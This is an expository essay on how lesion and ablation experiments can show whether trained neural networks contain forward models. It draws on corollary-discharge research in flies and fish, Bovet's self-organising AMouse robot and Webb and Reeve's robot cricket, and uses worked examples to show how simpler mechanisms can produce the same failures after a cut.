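# Identifying Internal Forward Models in Trained Neural Networks by Lesion and Ablation

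## What a forward model is and what cutting it involves

A forward model is a mechanism that predicts the next state of a system from its current state and the command just issued to it. The term comes from control theory, the engineering study of how to regulate machines and other changing systems. Neuroscientists adopted it to explain how animals cope with the sensory effects of their own movements. An artificial neural network may also learn something like a forward model during training, without being designed to have one. One way to look for it, borrowed from the study of brain damage, is to remove part of the network and observe what goes wrong.

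Bovet (2007), in *Robots with Self-Developing Brains*, let a small robot wander until its network had learned how its motors and senses vary together. The robot approached a lamp in zigzags when the learned connections from motors to senses were removed, and in an almost straight line when they were restored. Bovet concluded that these connections played the role of a forward model, but only "from an observer perspective", since the network had no separate predicting module. Whether this result, or any like it, shows that a trained network contains a predictor depends first on what counts as a forward model.

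### What the definition includes and leaves out

In symbols, a forward model computes

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the current state, $u_t$ is the command, and the hat marks a predicted value. For an arm, the state might be its position and velocity. Wolpert, Miall and Kawato (1998), in *Internal models in the cerebellum*, add a second function that converts the predicted state into the signals that the muscles, joints and skin should send back. Chaining the two functions gives a prediction of what a command will feel like.

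The function need not be an accurate simulation. Webb (2004), in *Neural mechanisms for prediction*, points out that a look-up table pairing each command with an expected sensory input could in principle serve as a forward model, and that any real predictor in a small brain is likely to be approximate. It is harder to determine how crude a predictor can be before it is no longer useful to call it a forward model, and that requires separate tests.

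An inverse model works in the opposite direction. It takes the current state and a desired change and returns the command that would produce that change, so it can serve directly as a controller. The two models are harder to tell apart in a working system than on paper. Wolpert and colleagues describe a scheme in which a forward model sits inside a fast internal loop that outputs the motor command, and the loop as a whole acts as an inverse model. Cutting the forward model in such a system would also ruin the control, so an experimenter could easily mistake the forward model for the controller.

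A memory of past input and a static map of the world are useful to a network, but they are not forward models either. The memory stores input that has already arrived, so its content at the moment of a command is the same whether the command is to turn left or right. The map stores where things are, and another process must apply a step to the left to get the resulting view. Damage to either could severely impair an agent's behaviour without affecting any predictions.

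A forward model is also not a planner. A planner must be able to predict the outcomes of commands it has not issued, compare those outcomes and choose among them. A system can predict the result of every movement it makes without being able to do this. Webb makes the same distinction for nervous systems, where an animal's brain may predict the results of its movements even if the animal cannot plan.

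### The moving eye and the turning fly

The idea of a forward model is much older than the name. When the eye moves, the image sweeps across the retina, yet the world appears to stand still. Descartes was perhaps the first to remark that this holds only for deliberate movements. Bovet retells a demonstration that Hermann von Helmholtz gave in the nineteenth century. If you close one eye and press gently on the other through the eyelid, the image shifts as it would in an ordinary eye movement, but no command has gone to the eye muscles, and the world seems to move.

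*Oculomotor proprioception and corollary discharge. Two strategies for spatially accurate movement* recounts that Helmholtz also saw the reverse of the demonstration, a command to move the eye without any movement. A patient who was blind in one eye developed a paralysed muscle in the other. When the patient tried to look sideways, the eye stayed still and the visual world jumped. Helmholtz inferred that the brain feeds the motor command back to the visual system and uses it to correct for the expected shift.

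In 1950, Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt in Germany and, independently, Roger Sperry in the United States turned this into an explicit theory. The German pair wrote of an "efference copy", and Sperry of a "corollary discharge". Von Holst and Mittelstaedt also introduced the word reafference for sensory input that an animal's own movement causes, as opposed to exafference, which the outside world causes. They started from the action and asked how it affected the senses. *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* presents their proposal as a rival to the reflex-arc picture of the nervous system, in which a stimulus comes in and a response goes out.

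Von Holst and Mittelstaedt's best-known experiment, which Fukutomi and Carlson (2020) discuss alongside Sperry's in *A History of Corollary Discharge*, used a fly. A fly has an optomotor reflex: when the whole visual field rotates, the fly turns with it, which keeps the view steady. A voluntary turn to the left also makes the visual field sweep to the right, so the reflex should turn the fly back, but it doesn't. One explanation is that the fly switches the reflex off while it turns. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt tested this by rotating the fly's head 180 degrees about its long axis, which reversed the horizontal direction of visual motion. Once the fly began to turn, it circled without stopping, which a switched-off reflex could not have caused. They proposed instead that the fly subtracts the visual motion it expects from the actual motion, and that with the head upside down, the expected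 motion added to the actual motion instead of cancelling it.

The experiment rules out a disabled reflex but does not establish subtraction. In 1951 Mittelstaedt himself pointed out that the behaviour required no efference copy. An internally generated urge to turn, added to an optomotor loop that is always running, would produce the same circling when the sign of the feedback was reversed.

Sperry's experiment was already a lesion study. He rotated one eye of a swellfish by 180 degrees, covered the other eye, and saw similar circling. He then removed various structures, including the balance organs, the forebrain, the cerebellum and parts of the optic tectum, the main visual centre of a fish's brain. The circling stopped only when he removed the part of the tectum that received input from the rotated eye. Sperry inferred that visual signals meet corollary discharge in the tectum. That may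 be right, but the lesion is weak evidence, because it also cut off the visual input that drives the circling. A fish with no corollary discharge anywhere in its brain would presumably have stopped circling after the same operation.

Webb notes that it was never clear whether the two terms from 1950 named the input to a forward model or its output. A literal copy of a motor command must be the input, yet von Holst and Mittelstaedt compared their efference copy to a photographic negative of the returning sensation, which could only be an output. The distinction matters because a command to a muscle and a pattern of motion on the retina are different kinds of signal, and the forward model has to convert one into the other before any subtraction can take place.

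Researchers who study forward models now mostly call the model's input the efference copy and its output, which reaches sensory areas, the corollary discharge. Physiologists often use the terms differently. Fukutomi and Carlson use corollary discharge for any motor-related timing signal that influences sensory processing, and keep efference copy for signals that subtract. Whitford and Ford (2026) explain in *A primer on corollary discharges* that the broader term is popular because these signals can leave the motor system at many levels and reach many levels of the sensory system, so they need not be exact copies.

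For lesion studies, it is helpful to use "efference copy" for the predictor's input, the copied motor command, and "corollary discharge" for its output, the prediction. Cutting the efference copy deprives the predictor of the command it needs, while cutting the corollary discharge stops an intact prediction from reaching the parts of the system that use it. Behaviour may fail in the same way in both cases, even though neither cut damages the predictor itself.

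### What prediction is good for

Predicting the result of a movement is useful because sensory feedback often arrives too late. Webb gives the example of cruise control in a car, where the command sets the throttle and a sensor measures the resulting speed. A controller that closes the throttle only when the sensor reads the speed limit will overshoot. People face the same problem when they hold things. Bovet describes someone holding a ketchup bottle in one hand and striking it with the other. The grip tightens in step with the blow. When another person strikes the bottle, the grip force lags behind the load, and the holder compensates by squeezing harder throughout.

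Delay also complicates the comparison between prediction and sensation, because the prediction is ready before the sensation arrives. Wolpert and colleagues discuss an engineering solution called the Smith predictor, which contains two forward models. One estimates the new state for immediate use in control. The other converts that estimate into expected sensory input and delays it to match the feedback delay, so that it coincides with the actual input.

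This comparison lets a system distinguish input it caused itself from all other input. An animal that subtracts the expected reafference, the sensory input produced by its own movement, is left with the input caused by the outside world. If a car with a flat tyre runs slower than its controller predicts, the controller should register that the car has changed rather than keep opening the throttle. The remaining error can also serve as a training signal.

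Reafference is sometimes useful. Mormyrid fish emit weak electric pulses and sense nearby objects by how they distort those pulses. Fukutomi and Carlson explain that a fish's own pulse is the signal for this task, but is noise when the fish is attending to the pulses of others. Separate sensory pathways serve the two behaviours, and corollary discharge affects each pathway differently. A pathway from motor to sensory areas may therefore enhance a response, and a search only for cancellation would miss such a pathway.

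A predictor can also run offline, to test an action before it is carried out. In Webb's car example, it could show that a sudden change of throttle would stall the engine. To do this, the predictor must work from a command that never reaches the engine. Webb treats this offline use as an optional extra.

Losing each of these uses should cause a different deficit. An agent that can't compensate for delay should move late or overshoot. An agent that can't cancel the sensory effects of its own motion should react as if the world had moved, which is roughly what Bovet's robot appeared to do. An agent that has lost only offline rehearsal might move normally and show a deficit only when it has to reject a bad option in advance.

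### Cutting after training, and training without

A lesion is the removal or silencing of part of a network after it has learned, with no retraining. In artificial networks this is usually called ablation, and the experimenter deletes or overwrites a unit, a connection or a direction of activity while the trained network runs. Machine-learning researchers also use "ablation study" for experiments in which they leave out a component and train the system again from the start.

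In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) trace the technical use of "ablation" to Allen Newell, who proposed removing components from complex systems to learn what each contributed. They observe that most ablation studies in deep learning now make their changes before training, often to justify a design choice. Their own experiments instead set weights to zero in networks already trained to detect objects in images.

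Removing a component before training and damaging it after training can lead to different conclusions about which components matter. One of these networks, DETR, has an encoder that processes the image before a decoder picks out the objects. When its developers removed the entire encoder before training, average precision fell by only 3.9 percentage points. Changes to other parts reduced it by about twice as much, so Hütten and colleagues expected the encoder to be the least sensitive of the components they tested, but it was the most sensitive. Randomly zeroing half of its attention weights after training lowered a measure of how well predicted boxes overlap the true ones by 39 points, more than the same treatment of any other part. The two experiments used different measures, so the encoder's rank can be compared between them but the sizes of the losses cannot. A version of DETR can learn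 to work without an encoder, but the version trained with one depended on it heavily.

Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, measured the gap in networks that label positions along a genome. Tian removed the blocks that let a trained network draw on distant positions, and separately trained networks without those blocks. On simulated genomes, removing the blocks after training reduced accuracy 8.3 times as much as training without them, and on real human sequences it reduced accuracy 16.1 times as much. The blocks also contained normalisation layers, which carried a summary of the whole sequence to every position. Removing the blocks destroyed part of that route, whereas a network trained without them obtained the summary through its remaining layers.

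Retraining therefore produces a different network, whose remaining parts have learned different functions. It can show whether a task or a learning process requires some component. Only removing the component from the trained network, with everything else held fixed, provides evidence about what that network contains and uses. Even then, the removed part may have had functions other than the one the experimenter meant to remove, as Tian's case shows.

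*A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues, 2025) shows how different the two questions can be. In the experiments it simulates, a ribbon ties one of a baby's limbs to a mobile above the crib, and the baby comes to move that limb more than the others. The simulated baby is a small network with 600 outputs for muscle commands and one for the predicted response of the mobile. When the researchers stopped prediction errors from adjusting the weights but otherwise trained the network the same way, it never learned to favour the connected limb.

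So in this model, the network needs prediction to learn, but once trained it does not use its prediction to move. The prediction is an output alongside the muscle commands, and it affects later movement only by changing the weights. If someone froze the weights after training and deleted that output, the limbs would move exactly as before. The retrained ablation makes the predictor look indispensable, while a lesion to the finished network would make it look unused, and both results would be correct.

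### Necessity and sufficiency

*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes ablation as a test of whether a component is necessary for the observed behaviour. A necessary component need not predict anything. If a car's speed sensor is disconnected, the cruise control fails, but the sensor only measures speed. A failure after a cut therefore shows that the behaviour depended on the part that was cut, but does not by itself show what that part was doing. If the cut missed its target, the failure may not show even that. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted directions of activity that appeared to hold a given quantity and found that a newly trained probe could still recover the quantity from the remaining activity.

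To test sufficiency, the experimenter supplies a signal by itself and looks for the effect. Helmholtz's patient was an accidental example. The eye did not move, so no shift of the image could explain the jump, and the attempt to look sideways was enough to produce it in an otherwise working visual system. The equivalent test for Bovet's robot would be to activate the motor-to-vision connections while the wheels stood still and check whether the visual side of the network shifted in the direction and by the amount that a real turn would have required.

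## A robot whose learned motor-to-vision connections cancel its own motion

A robot that steers by two reflexes can have the same problem as von Holst and Mittelstaedt's fly. Webb and Reeve, in *Reafferent or redundant*, describe a robot that modelled the female cricket, which walks towards a male's song. Each time the robot turned towards a loudspeaker, its optomotor reflex turned it back. Doubling the speed of these turns did not help, because the faster turns produced a stronger visual signal, which peaked just as each turn ended.

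Bovet recreated this conflict at the University of Zurich, with a lamp in place of the loudspeaker and, more importantly, a robot that started with neither reflex. Both reflexes, and whatever kept them from counteracting each other, had to develop in a network whose connections all began at zero.

### The robot and its signals

The robot, called AMouse, was 16 cm high and 6 cm across and weighed about 300 grams. It ran on a Khepera, a small two-wheeled research platform, and carried a camera pointed at a curved mirror, which gave it a 360-degree view. It also had whiskers made of rat hair, but Bovet did not use them in this experiment.

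The network received four kinds of signal, which Bovet calls modalities. Six neurons held the readings of six light sensors at the front of the robot. An array of 110 by 40 neurons held the optic flow, the horizontal motion of the image at each point in the camera's view. The third signal was a simulated battery level, which rose whenever the robot reached the lamp. Two motor neurons held the robot's forward speed and turning speed.

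Every modality sent connections to every other. The optic-flow neurons could therefore affect the motors, as in an ordinary reflex, and the motor neurons could also affect the optic-flow part of the network. Most robot controllers of the time had no such return path unless a designer added one.

### How the connections form

Bovet represented each modality $M$ by five populations of neurons. One holds the current signal, $B^M$, and another the same signal a moment earlier, $A^M$. A third holds the change between them, $D^M$. The fourth, $C^M$, receives the input from all the other modalities, and Bovet calls it the "desired" state. The fifth, $E^M$, holds the difference between the desired state and the current one:

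$$D^M(t) = B^M(t) - A^M(t), \qquad E^M(t) = C^M(t) - B^M(t)$$

(For the light sensors, Bovet replaced plain subtraction with an estimate of how the pattern of light had moved sideways.)

The connections change by a Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, under which a connection strengthens when the neurons it links are active together. Here the rule pairs the current state of one modality with the change in another:

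$$W^{MN}(t+1) = W^{MN}(t) + \eta\, B^M(t)\, D^N(t)^{\mathsf T}, \qquad W^{MN}(0) = 0$$

where $W^{MN}$ is the table of weights from modality $N$ to modality $M$, and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.01. Activity then travels through these weights from the "desired change" of each modality to the desired state of the others:

$$C^M(t+1) = \sum_{N \neq M} W^{MN}(t)\, E^N(t)$$

For the motor modality, $C^M$ is also the command that goes to the wheels.

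Bovet arrived at this arrangement by fixing problems in simpler ones. In the simplest version, each signal had a single neuron and all the neurons excited one another directly, so pairs of neurons kept each other on forever. The network also learned very little, because the brightness of an image has no consistent relation to how a robot is moving. Bovet therefore added neurons for change in the image, which is consistently related to the robot's motion. Pairing a state with a change also avoids spurious connections. A plain Hebbian rule would connect two unrelated signals that are always positive, because their product is positive on average. But if one is constant and the other rises and falls in a regular cycle, the product of the first and the rate of change of the second averages out to zero.

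In the second version, the robot instead turned faster and faster, because turning produced optic flow, which excited the motor neurons that had been active during similar flow in the past. Bovet solved this by learning from one pair of populations, $B$ and $D$, and sending activity through another pair, $E$ and $C$. A sensory signal then affects the motors only to the extent that it differs from the desired state.

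Bovet stresses that "desired" is a label for the reader's convenience. The network contains no goal or reward mechanism, and the battery signal follows the same rule as all the other signals.

Bovet first drove the robot at random around a flat arena with the lamp at one side. The robot was usually facing the lamp when it arrived, so a rise in battery level became linked to strong light on the central sensors. Sideways movement of the light pattern became linked to turning. Optic flow and turning became linked in both directions, since the image moves left when the robot turns right. The weights from the motor modality to the battery and light modalities stayed close to zero because changes in speed don't consistently predict the robot's charge or the lamp's position.

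### Four conditions

After this training, Bovet held the desired battery level high, put the robot in the arena and let it drive itself. An overhead camera tracked a marker on the robot. Bovet also ran the same conditions in simulation.

Bovet first switched off the optic-flow sensor. The robot headed for the lamp and kept itself pointed at it. Bovet then added random noise to the wheel motors, with the sensor still off. The robot's paths became more winding and it often missed the lamp, as expected of a robot with no visual measure of its own rotation.

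In the third condition, Bovet turned the optic-flow sensor back on but removed every connection leaving the motor modality. The robot corrected many of the slips that the noise caused, and its paths were straighter than before. But the paths had a distinct zigzag, because the robot turned towards the lamp, away and then back. It still sometimes missed the lamp.

Bovet then put the missing connections back and changed nothing else. The zigzag disappeared, the paths were almost as straight as those without noise, and the robot hardly ever missed the lamp.

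### Where the zigzag comes from

Suppose the lamp is to the robot's left. The high desired battery level sends the desired state of the light sensors a pattern in which the light is straight ahead. The difference between the actual and desired states amounts to the light moving right, which the network has learned to associate with turning left, so the robot turns left.

The optomotor reflex, which like the other reflex was not designed, works through the optic-flow neurons. If a wheel slips and the robot swings to the right, the view flows left. The desired flow is about zero, so the flow must change towards the right. That change is associated with turning left, so the robot turns left and corrects the slip.

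In the third condition, the two reflexes first work together and then conflict. The light modality also has learned connections to the optic-flow modality, and these set up a desired flow to the right at the start of a left turn. The optic-flow neurons therefore briefly help the turn. As the robot gathers speed, the actual flow to the right exceeds the desired flow, so the difference between them changes sign and the optic-flow neurons command a turn to the right. This cancels the turn towards the lamp and then turns the robot away from it, leaving the lamp off to one side again.

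With the motor connections restored, the commanded turning speed differs from the current one at the start of a left turn. The motor-to-flow weights convert this difference into more rightward flow in the desired state. When the actual rightward flow arrives, much less of it is left unmatched to trigger the reflex. No command causes a slip, so the connections add no matching flow and the reflex can still correct it.

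Written out, the contribution of the motor modality to the desired flow is

$$\hat{y}_{\text{flow}}(t+1) = W^{\text{flow},\,\text{motor}}\left[\,C^{\text{motor}}(t) - B^{\text{motor}}(t)\,\right]$$

This has the form of a forward model, with $B^{\text{motor}}$ as the current state and $C^{\text{motor}}$ as the command, but it is very crude. During a steady turn, the command equals the current speed, so the bracket is zero and the connections predict no flow even though the view is sweeping past. Bovet describes the cancellation only for the moment when the robot starts to turn. That may be enough for a robot that makes many small corrections on its way to a lamp, but it would not be enough for a fly that kept circling.

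### A robot with the forward model built in

Bovet chose the lamp task to allow comparison with the robot in Russo, Webb and colleagues (2005), *A cricket-inspired Neural Network For FeedForward Compensation and Multisensory Integration*. That robot tracked sound, as crickets do, and its designers gave it separate components for turning towards the sound, the optomotor reflex and prediction. The predictor took the turning response and computed the visual motion that the turn should cause. The robot filtered out that motion and could still detect rotation from other sources.

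Russo and colleagues set the predictor's parameters partly from data. They recorded the robot as it tracked sound, adjusted the parameters by trial and error to fit the recordings, and then improved them with a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions. Both robots therefore got their link between turning and visual motion from experience. The difference is that Russo and colleagues decided in advance that there would be a predictor, what input it would receive and what it would do.

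Bovet reproduces plots of the paths taken by Webb and Reeve's robot under a matching series of conditions. The paths wander when the motors are noisy, zigzag when the optomotor reflex is turned on, and straighten when the predictor is added. They closely resemble the paths in Bovet's own plots, which shows that this behaviour does not require a separately designed predictor. The resemblance is much weaker evidence that the two robots work the same way internally, because Webb and Reeve found in simulation that subtracting a predicted signal and blocking the visual input during turns gave almost identical behaviour.

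### How good the evidence is

The comparison between the third and fourth conditions is a proper lesion experiment, because the noise and the sensors were unchanged. Bovet cut every connection leaving the motor modality, but the weights to the battery and light modalities were close to zero, so their loss could hardly have mattered. In effect, the lesion removed only the motor-to-flow connections. These came from both the forward-speed neuron and the turning neuron, and Bovet did not test the two separately.

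The measurements are much less satisfactory. Bovet doesn't report how many runs each condition had, how often the robot reached the lamp, or how straight its paths were, and includes no statistical test. The results are plotted paths and descriptions such as "often" and "hardly ever". Both of the most important conditions included noise, so readers have to distinguish by eye the zigzag caused by competing reflexes from the wobbles caused by noise. Running the cut network without noise would have made this much easier. The experiment was also first reported in the thesis, where Bovet lists earlier publications for several other chapters but none for this one.

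Bovet also does not mention freezing the weights during the test runs. If the Hebbian rule was still running, the remaining connections could have kept changing after the cut, and the robot would have had more experience by the fourth condition than by the third. The effect may have been small because the learning rate was so low, but running the two conditions in the opposite order would have been an easy way to rule it out.

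There is a more serious problem with the sign of the motor-to-flow weights, which decides whether they cancel anything. In explaining the fourth condition, Bovet writes that acceleration to the left goes with flow to the right, which is what cancellation requires. But the caption of the diagram cited in support pairs acceleration to the right with flow to the right. This could simply be a misprint. Unfortunately, the learning rule can produce either result. Let $m(t)$ be the turning speed, and let the view flow at $-k\,m(t-L)$, where $k$ is a positive constant and $L$ is the delay, in time steps, before the flow registers. After a long random drive, the weight is proportional to

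$$-k \sum_t m(t-L)\,\left[\,m(t) - m(t-1)\,\right]$$

With no delay, the sum is positive because $m(t)$ matches itself better than it matches the speed one step earlier. The weight is then negative, and the connections predict flow in the correct direction, opposite to the turn. With a delay of one step, the sum has nearly the same size but the opposite sign, and the connections predict flow in the wrong direction. They would then add to the optomotor reflex at the start of each turn. If the path still straightened, something else would be the cause, such as a general damping of changes in speed.

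The main text is probably right and the caption wrong, since the rest of Bovet's account is coherent. A plot of predicted flow against actual flow during a few turns would have settled the question, but the thesis doesn't include one.

Such a plot would also have shown whether the prediction was the right size, which the learning rule does not guarantee. Bovet set the rate of forgetting to zero, so the weights keep growing for as long as the correlations last, and a longer random drive gives a larger predicted flow for the same command. A rule that learned from prediction errors would stop changing the weights once the errors were gone. Across the thesis, Bovet found that the general character of the behaviour did not depend much on settings such as the learning rate. This makes it somewhat less likely that the result came from a lucky choice of training time, but it does not replace measuring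 the prediction.

### Does the forward model exist only for the observer?

Having found a forward model in a network that nobody had designed to contain one, Bovet asks whether forward models are "mere artificial constructs". Researchers who model crickets start by assuming that signals run from the senses to the motors. They build one reflex for sound and another for vision, discover that the two conflict, and add a predictor to fix the conflict. Bovet argues that the conflict never arises if the connections run both ways from the start. The predictor might then correct a mistake in the model and have no counterpart in the animal.

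This reflects what Bovet calls the frame-of-reference problem. Behaviour comes from a brain, a body and an environment acting together, so an observer cannot infer the internal mechanism from the behaviour. "Phototactic reflex", "optomotor reflex" and "forward model" name parts of the robot's behaviour, and on Bovet's view the robot need not have a part corresponding to each name.

The general point is correct, but it weakens the case for a forward model here less than Bovet suggests. Bovet had more than behavioural evidence, because the motor-to-flow weights are stored in the robot's memory and removing them brought back the conflict between the reflexes. So the conflict does arise in a network with connections in both directions, and one particular block of those connections prevents it. The experiment shows that nobody has to design a predictor as a separate module, but it does not show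 that the robot lacks one.

Bovet's argument also depends on the network being more neutral than it is. Each modality has a population that subtracts the current state from the desired one. Cancelling an expected sensation requires this same subtraction, so Bovet built in the operation, and the robot learned only which pattern of flow to feed into it. Bovet also grouped the weights by modality, which made the relevant ones easy to find and cut.

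Webb raises the better objection that the word "predictor" can be stretched to cover almost any feedback system, because the system's goal can always be described as a prediction of the state it will reach. A thermostat set to 20 degrees would then predict 20 degrees. Bovet's desired-flow population is open to this objection because it adds a target from the light sensors to an expectation from the motors. Webb's test is whether the system has to transform the command to obtain the prediction or merely copies a goal. The light input looks more like a goal. The motor input qualifies as a forward model because a single number for turning speed has to be transformed into a pattern across 4,400 optic-flow neurons.

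The best reply to Bovet's doubt is that a description can be wrong even if it exists only for an observer. If the motor-to-flow weights predict the results of commanded turns, then removing them should disrupt commanded turns and leave the correction of slips largely intact. In the third condition, the robot without those weights did still correct slips. Webb also asks whether a supposed predictor adapts when the link between movement and sensation changes. Bovet could have tested this by reversing the direction of the optic-flow signal and driving the robot at random again. The motor-to-flow weights should then shrink to zero and grow back with the opposite sign, whereas a connection that merely switched the optomotor reflex off during turns would have no direction to reverse. Because the network does not discount earlier training, the weights should take about as long to reach zero as they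 took to learn originally.

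## What the failure proves: prediction against simpler explanations

When Bovet's robot zigzagged after losing its motor-to-vision connections, it was natural to conclude that those connections had carried a prediction. That conclusion needs four premises, in which "coupling" means the set of learned connections that the experimenter cuts:

1. The behaviour fails after the cut.
2. The cut removed only the signal that the coupling carries.
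3. The failure is the one that a missing prediction would cause.
4. No other role for the coupling would cause the same failure.

Careful measurement can establish the first premise. The second is false if the cut also damages something else, and the third needs a theory of what prediction does for the behaviour. The fourth is the hardest to defend because it covers every other mechanism that could occupy the same place in the network. Repeating the experiment does not help if cutting a rival mechanism would cause the same failure, because further identical failures would not change the relative odds of the two explanations.

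### One turn in numbers

Suppose an agent with an optomotor reflex wants to turn. Let $w$ be its actual turning rate, $u$ the commanded rate, $d$ a push from outside, such as a gust or a slipping wheel, and $p$ the turn that a forward model predicts. The reflex opposes any rotation that the prediction does not account for, with a gain of $k$:

$$w = u + d - k(w - p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \frac{u + d + kp}{1 + k}$$

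(Using the same units for $w$ and $p$ skips the conversion into visual motion.)

If $u = 10$, $k = 4$ and there is no disturbance, an intact forward model predicts a turn of 10, and the agent turns at 10. Without the prediction, $p = 0$ and the agent turns at 2, because the reflex cancels four fifths of the turn.

We can replace the forward model with a switch that turns the reflex off whenever the agent commands a turn. With the reflex off, $w = u + d$, so the agent again turns at 10. Cutting the switch's signal leaves the reflex on, and the rate again falls to 2. This agent's behavior matches the original's both before and after the cut, even though the switch's signal carries no information about the speed or direction of the turn.

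A disturbance during the turn distinguishes the agent with the forward model from the agent with the switch. With $d = 5$, the agent with the forward model turns at 11, because the reflex still opposes the uncommanded part of the rotation. The agent with the switch turns at 15, because nothing opposes the disturbance. After the cut both turn at 3, so the disturbance distinguishes them only while they are intact.

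### A stronger command

Even the disturbance test can't rule out every simpler explanation. Suppose the coupling boosts the command from 10 to 50 so that the turn overpowers the reflex, without predicting or switching anything. The reflex divides 50 by 5, so the agent turns at 10. With the disturbance it turns at 11, the same as the agent with the forward model. Cutting the coupling removes the boost, and the agent turns at 2 without the disturbance and 3 with it. No steady measurement in this example can distinguish the boost from the forward model, because $u$ and $kp$ enter the formula as a sum, and the total is 50 in both cases.

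The equation assumes that the reflex acts instantly, and real reflexes don't. Suppose the reflex smooths its input over a time constant $\tau$, so that its output $r$ follows

$$\tau \frac{dr}{dt} = -r + k(w - p), \qquad w = u + d - r$$

With an accurate prediction, the reflex has nothing to respond to, and the agent turns at 10 from start to finish. With a boosted command, the turn starts at 50, before the reflex has built up, and then settles:

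$$w(t) = 10 + 40\,e^{-5t/\tau}$$

When the command ends, the reflex is still pushing back at 40, so the agent swings the other way before coming to rest. This swing has the same area as the overshoot at the start, so the two cancel and the total angle turned is the same as with a forward model. An experimenter who measures only where the agent ends up will miss the difference. The measurement also has to be fast, because if the reflex has a time constant of 100 milliseconds, the overshoot fades with a time constant of 20 milliseconds.

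A boost to the command could avoid the overshoot if it grew at the same pace as the reflex. The coupling would then also be making a prediction from the command alone, but of how strongly the agent's own reflex will respond to the turn rather than of its visual input. The two explanations would still differ in where the signal enters, and recording from the neurons that drive the reflex would distinguish them. Those neurons stay quiet during the turn if the signal cancels the visual input, but are active if it strengthens the command and the motors overpower them. Such recordings are easy to make in an artificial network and often difficult in an animal.

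### Five schemes for a robot cricket

Webb and Reeve compared five ways for their robot to combine turns towards a cricket's song with the optomotor reflex. Scaled addition boosts the turning command. Early inhibition blocks the visual signal before the reflex smooths it over time, and late inhibition blocks it afterwards. Subtraction, which Webb and Reeve call "efferent copy", subtracts the visual signal expected from the turn. In the follow-on scheme, the turning command enters the visual side as a false signal of rotation instead of going directly to the motors, and the reflex turns the robot by correcting for that signal.

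In a 1980 study of hoverflies, Collett showed that addition, subtraction and follow-on all reduce to adding two signals with suitable gains. In the worked example, all three supply a command of 50, which subtraction reaches as 10 plus 4 times 10 and follow-on as 4 times a false signal of 12.5. Collett also showed that the equivalence fails when the reflexes differ in speed. Webb and Reeve ran into this problem when they could not find gains that made simple addition work on their robot. A lesion would at least identify follow-on, since cutting its signal should eliminate the turn.

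Webb and Reeve first simulated a cricket on a treadmill that started 60 degrees away from the sound and turned until it was within 10 degrees. Under addition and late inhibition, the cricket bounced back after each turn. Follow-on made the turns smoother. Early inhibition and subtraction looked almost identical, and Webb and Reeve doubted that anyone could detect even the larger differences through the noise of a real cricket's movements.

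Early inhibition and subtraction matched in the simulation, as expected. Every turning signal had the same strength, and Webb and Reeve mention no outside rotation in this run. Subtracting exactly the expected visual motion leaves nothing to drive the reflex, and so does blocking the motion altogether. The match shows that undisturbed turns cannot distinguish the two schemes, but not that the schemes are the same in general.

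Webb and Reeve then opened the loop, so the simulated cricket's turns no longer changed what it saw or heard. This copied a 1991 experiment on real crickets by Böhm, Schildberger and Huber. The sound came from the left, the right or straight ahead while the visual scene rotated left or right or stayed still. Addition, subtraction and follow-on gave identical patterns of turning when averaged over time. The two forms of inhibition matched each other but differed from the rest because their effect levelled off. With the scene rotating to the right, for instance, the simulated cricket turned at the same average rate whether the sound came from the right or from straight ahead.

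Böhm and colleagues interpreted their crickets' behaviour as simple addition. Webb and Reeve saw hints of the levelling-off in the same data, but a cricket that had reached its top turning speed would produce it too. They could safely rule out only the possibility that the crickets ignored the visual scene. They suggested looking at the full spread of turning directions instead of the average. When sound and scene conflict, the spread should have two peaks if a cricket switches between following one and following the other, and one peak if it blends the two.

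In the robot version of the test, Webb and Reeve attached the speaker to the robot with a plastic ruler, rotated the robot at 12 degrees per second and recorded the turns it tried to make without letting it make them. Unexpectedly, the visual rotation had hardly any effect under either form of inhibition. Each response to a chirp lasted about 400 milliseconds, long enough to fill the gap before the next chirp, so the robot inhibited its optomotor reflex almost continuously. The same scheme had therefore produced two different patterns of results, depending on a timing detail unrelated to how the robot combined its signals.

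### Inhibition that is partly a prediction

For the final tests, Webb and Reeve let the robot drive to the speaker under the control of simulated neurons. They statistically compared 30 runs in each of three conditions: no optomotor reflex, addition, and inhibition. They scored each path's directness by combining its average heading, its variability and the time it took.

Both versions of the reflex made the robot's paths more direct and did not differ significantly. But with addition, the robot often failed to complete its turns. When it started from the side, it averaged 18.75 sound-driven turns towards the side where the sound began and 1.2 the other way. Webb and Reeve then disturbed the robot with random turns. Inhibition now gave significantly more direct paths than addition, and addition was no longer significantly better than no reflex. Follow-on also gave direct paths, but they left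 it out of the statistics because passing the sound signal through the visual neurons had changed the timing of the turns.

Webb and Reeve did not build a separate subtraction circuit. They argued that exact cancellation would need a complete forward model of the motors, the surroundings and the sensor, which a few simple connections could not provide. This standard is too strict, since a rough prediction is still a prediction. Their own inhibition circuit is an example. It cancelled visual motion only in the direction that the turn should cause and only up to a certain strength. They acknowledged that it had "some of the character of efferent copy".

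In the worked example, this circuit ignores visual motion of up to 10 in the expected direction. With a push of 5 in the direction of the turn, the agent turns at 11, the same rate as the agent with the forward model, because the reflex opposes the excess. With a push of 5 against the turn, the agent turns at only 5, because the visual motion is weaker than expected and the circuit ignores all of it. A forward model would detect the shortfall and raise the rate to 9. An experimenter who pushes the agent in only one direction could easily mistake this kind of inhibition for full prediction.

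With the same command and reflex gain throughout, the mechanisms give the following turning rates:

| Mechanism | No push | Push with the turn | Push against the turn | Visual feedback doubled | Coupling at half strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward model | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5.6 | 6 |
| On-off switch | 10 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 2 or 10 |
| Boosted command | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5.6 | 6 |
| Inhibition up to the expected amount | 10 | 11 | 5 | 5.6 | 6 |
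| Any of these after the cut | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.1 | – |

### Webb's criteria

A year after the robot study, Webb proposed three criteria for deciding whether a motor signal that alters an animal's sensory processing counts as predictive. The signal should specifically enhance or suppress the sensory input that matters to the behaviour. It should match the expected feedback in size and timing, and it should adapt when the link between movement and sensation changes.

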